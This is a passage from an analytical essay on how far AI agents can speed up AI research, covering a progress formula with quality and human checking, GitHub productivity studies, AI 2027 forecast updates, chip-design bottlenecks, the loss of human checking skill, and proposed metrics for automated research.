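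The table also includes 0.55, a value that *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The table's last two columns assume that people must check every result, and that checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work. A team that only checked results could then approve at most five times its old output, however many agents it ran, so N is 5 instead of 16.

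| Value of *a* | Progress, N = 16, s = 0.5 | Break-even s, N = 16 | Progress, N = 5, s = 0.5 | Break-even s, N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 0.55 | 2.3 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 0.38 |

Checking removes most of the gain, and when *a* is 0.4, research at half quality becomes slightly slower than it was before automation. Owen and Bye thought a person would have to check everything in their models' write-ups, so this is a realistic worry for current systems.

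The formula also assumes that quantity can always make up for quality. That holds for some work and fails for other work. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 5 per cent chance of success. Sixteen independent attempts have a combined chance of

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

which is better than one expert with an even chance. If the chance for each attempt is zero, 16 attempts or 16,000 achieve nothing. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. With a cheap and reliable score, software picks it out at once. Without one, the laboratory has 16 results and no easy way to tell which is right.

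Agents also need computing power to run. If a company moved a quarter of its computing from experiments to agents, the 2.3 in the table would fall to about 2.0 with *a* at 0.55.

### More code without more products

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested whether extra output at one stage of software development reaches the end of the process. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2026 were using it privately.

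| Stage of the work | Output after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Each stage needs more human effort and yields a smaller gain than the one before. Demirer and colleagues also followed four large app stores. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four stores, and a larger share of new apps attracted hardly any users. It is unclear from the data whether the extra apps were poor or whether people take time to find new ones. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is the kind most like an AI laboratory's research code.

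In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar pattern in 300 million work events from 718 firms. AI agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully reach the firms' software output because code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

Demirer and colleagues summarise the effect as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value well below 1 means that each is of little use without the other. If A is the amount of AI output, H is human effort and the two have equal weight, the standard formula with that elasticity is

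output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

With human effort fixed at 1, raising A to 2.8 lifts output to 1.24, and raising A without limit lifts it only to 1.26. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, and a smaller human share would raise the ceiling.

The progress formula has no such ceiling, because more labour always adds some progress. Forecasts of AI research therefore depend heavily on which formula fits it better. METR's figures imply that AI made Anthropic's progress 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast, depending on the calculation. This exceeds the 1.26 ceiling, so either human effort has less weight in AI research than in the example, or AI can replace more of it there than in ordinary software.

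### What the current forecasts assume about quality

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The group's later forecasts put this further off. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had become only slightly earlier. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

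The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. From it, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They stress that 1.7 times the progress means much more than researchers who are 1.7 times as productive. In the progress formula, with computing power fixed and *a* at 0.55, effective research labour has to rise by a factor of

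1.7^(1/0.55) ≈ 2.6

They then projected the trend forward in several ways. The assumption about quality is clearest in the projection of "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. A straight-line projection of recent progress in research taste gave a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Projecting the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported gave mid-2028. A fuller model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027, and its forecast became slower when they also assumed a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. In that model's typical run, AI's research taste reached the median researcher's level by September 2026.

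The quality of AI's research judgement (s) would therefore have to be close to an ordinary researcher's now and exceed the best researcher's within about a year. Public tests give little evidence that it is near an ordinary researcher's level now. Agents dropped promising ideas after one bad result, and when models designed tests of AI for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful. Anthropic's unreleased models may have better judgement, but the public cannot check because the company redacted most of the key evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

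The 1.7 figure may also be too high. METR considered training compute, but Tadepalli points to the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, so some of the speed-up comes from the extra hardware. If research labour and computing power both rose 1.9-fold, progress would also rise 1.9-fold. With *a* at 0.55, the extra labour alone would have raised it only 1.42-fold, less than half of the increase. Tadepalli's calculation also puts AI's share below half, whereas METR puts it at 80 per cent.

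The AI 2027 forecasters have a mixed record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and by July they put it at about 75 per cent. Their record is more useful than most because they graded themselves and published the shortfall. But a forecast that moved so far on one company's figures could move back just as quickly if those figures turn out to be wrong. Lorica, however, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

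Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. This forecast needs a different assumption, that persistence and breadth can replace excellent judgement, so that a company can make up for a low s with many attempts and a reliable score. Patel also expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into a single year. If that meant ten years' progress in one, with computing power fixed and quality equal to the experts', research labour would have to rise 46-fold with *a* at 0.6 and 316-fold with *a* at 0.4. Companies might run that many agents, but the agents would compete with experiments for the same chips.

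Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance at more than 50 per cent. The 2040 date is not directly comparable with the others, because full automation covers all work, including physical work, and not only AI research. For the 2040 date to be right, AI would have to stay well below expert quality on some necessary tasks for more than a decade. The table has precedents in custom circuits and kernels, though neither involved a tool that could move from one job to another. A small value of *a* would also support a later date, because agents would then add little without more computing power. Even so, Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able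 to beat any video game on the Steam store, and the two agree that the difference between their probabilities is not huge.

More data may not settle these disagreements. Toner and colleagues found that people on both sides had ready explanations for contrary evidence. When a model fails at operating a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic sees a limit to its intelligence, while an optimist blames the software connecting it to the computer. When AI automates another set of tasks, an optimist expects faster progress on the rest, while a sceptic says that AI has done the easily scored tasks and progress will soon stall. Past automation includes examples of both faster progress and stalls.

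### Why chips are different

Many parts of chip design are easy to score, and AI has improved some of them quickly, as OpenAI's work on AMD's circuits showed. But engineers must still verify that a design behaves correctly in every situation it may meet. A factory then takes months to make the first chips, which engineers must test before the company sells any.

A hypothetical chip project takes 24 months: 6 to write and lay out the circuits, 10 to verify them, 5 to manufacture the first chips and 3 to test them. If automation cut the circuit work to nothing, the project would take 18 months, only 1.3 times as fast. If it also halved verification, the project would take 13 months, or 1.8 times as fast. Even with instant design and verification, manufacturing and testing would take eight months, so the project could be at most three times as fast. A company can work on several chips at once,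 so automation could more than triple the number of designs it produces, but each chip would still take at least eight months.

Errors are also much harder to undo. A programmer can correct faulty software in an afternoon, but a flaw in a finished chip can mean new masks and another pass through the factory. In the example, that would add about eight months. Suppose the chip has 200 blocks, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of an undetected flaw serious enough to require this. The chance that at least one block has such a flaw is

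1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

If automated design raised the risk for each block to 1 per cent, the chance would be 87 per cent. The progress formula does not work here, because twice as many blocks at half the quality would make the chip worse. Extra labour would help only if it went into finding errors.

Verification is much easier when a trusted version of a block already exists, as it did for AMD's improvements, because software can check whether the new version behaves identically. A new processor has no trusted version, so its engineers have to work out what correct behaviour is before they can check for it. AI is therefore likely to improve existing blocks well before companies trust it with whole new designs.

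Better chips also speed up AI research by adding computing power. If a new design made a company's chips 14 per cent faster, and *a* were 0.55, research progress would rise by about 6 per cent. This feedback is slower than the one from better training methods because the company would have to wait for the factory to make the chips.

### Losing the skill to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of factories and power plants automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, and then ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators who seldom do the work by hand lose the skill, and they need it most during a failure, when conditions are unusual. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills that they learned before automation and that their successors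 will not have.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about AI research. If agents write the code and run the experiments, researchers may lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors, even as the agents produce more work to check. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Chen and Stratton's finding that code reviewers were overloaded suggests that the need for oversight is already rising in ordinary software firms, although their study did not measure skill.

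Compilers are the best counterexample to the worry that skill loss is dangerous. Most programmers lost the ability to write good assembly code, but this did little harm because compilers seldom make mistakes and a small group of specialists kept the skill. Chan and colleagues make the related point that high-level languages let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. But research agents are far less reliable than compilers, and their mistakes can be harder to detect. A definite test can usually reveal a compiler error, but there may be no such test for a weak conclusion in a research paper. Skill loss is therefore most dangerous in the middle stage, when agents do most of the work but still make errors that only an expert would notice.

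Automation could also improve checking. Agents leave detailed records of their work, companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept, and researchers who no longer do routine coding could spend the time on review. But a company racing its competitors may prefer to use that time for more experiments.

### What companies could measure

Existing public data provide little information about the quality of automated research, so both papers propose better measures. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how well AI does "messy" tasks, which have vague goals, need a lot of background knowledge or involve other people. Most benchmarks omit such tasks because they are hard to score. They also suggest tracking what share of a company's experimental computing goes to experiments that AI designed. This would be a good sign of how far managers trust AI's judgment about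 which experiments are worth running, since bad ideas waste expensive computing power. A third proposal is to track how quickly AI moves from one level of research work to the next, because direct evidence about the highest level may not appear until shortly before full automation.

Chan and colleagues list 14 metrics, including randomised trials of people working with and without AI, how researchers spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to equipment instead of staff. Some need only records that companies already keep, such as the number of researchers or the list of actions that AI agents may take without permission. Others need more work, such as rechecking past AI-written research to count the defects that a company's reviewers missed.

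That count is the most relevant to s and to Bainbridge's problem, and it is among the hardest to collect. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. They would consider it a serious warning if a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's work. Because companies may refuse to publish such figures for commercial reasons, Chan and colleagues propose confidential reports to governments or outside auditors, and industry-wide totals that would not identify any company.
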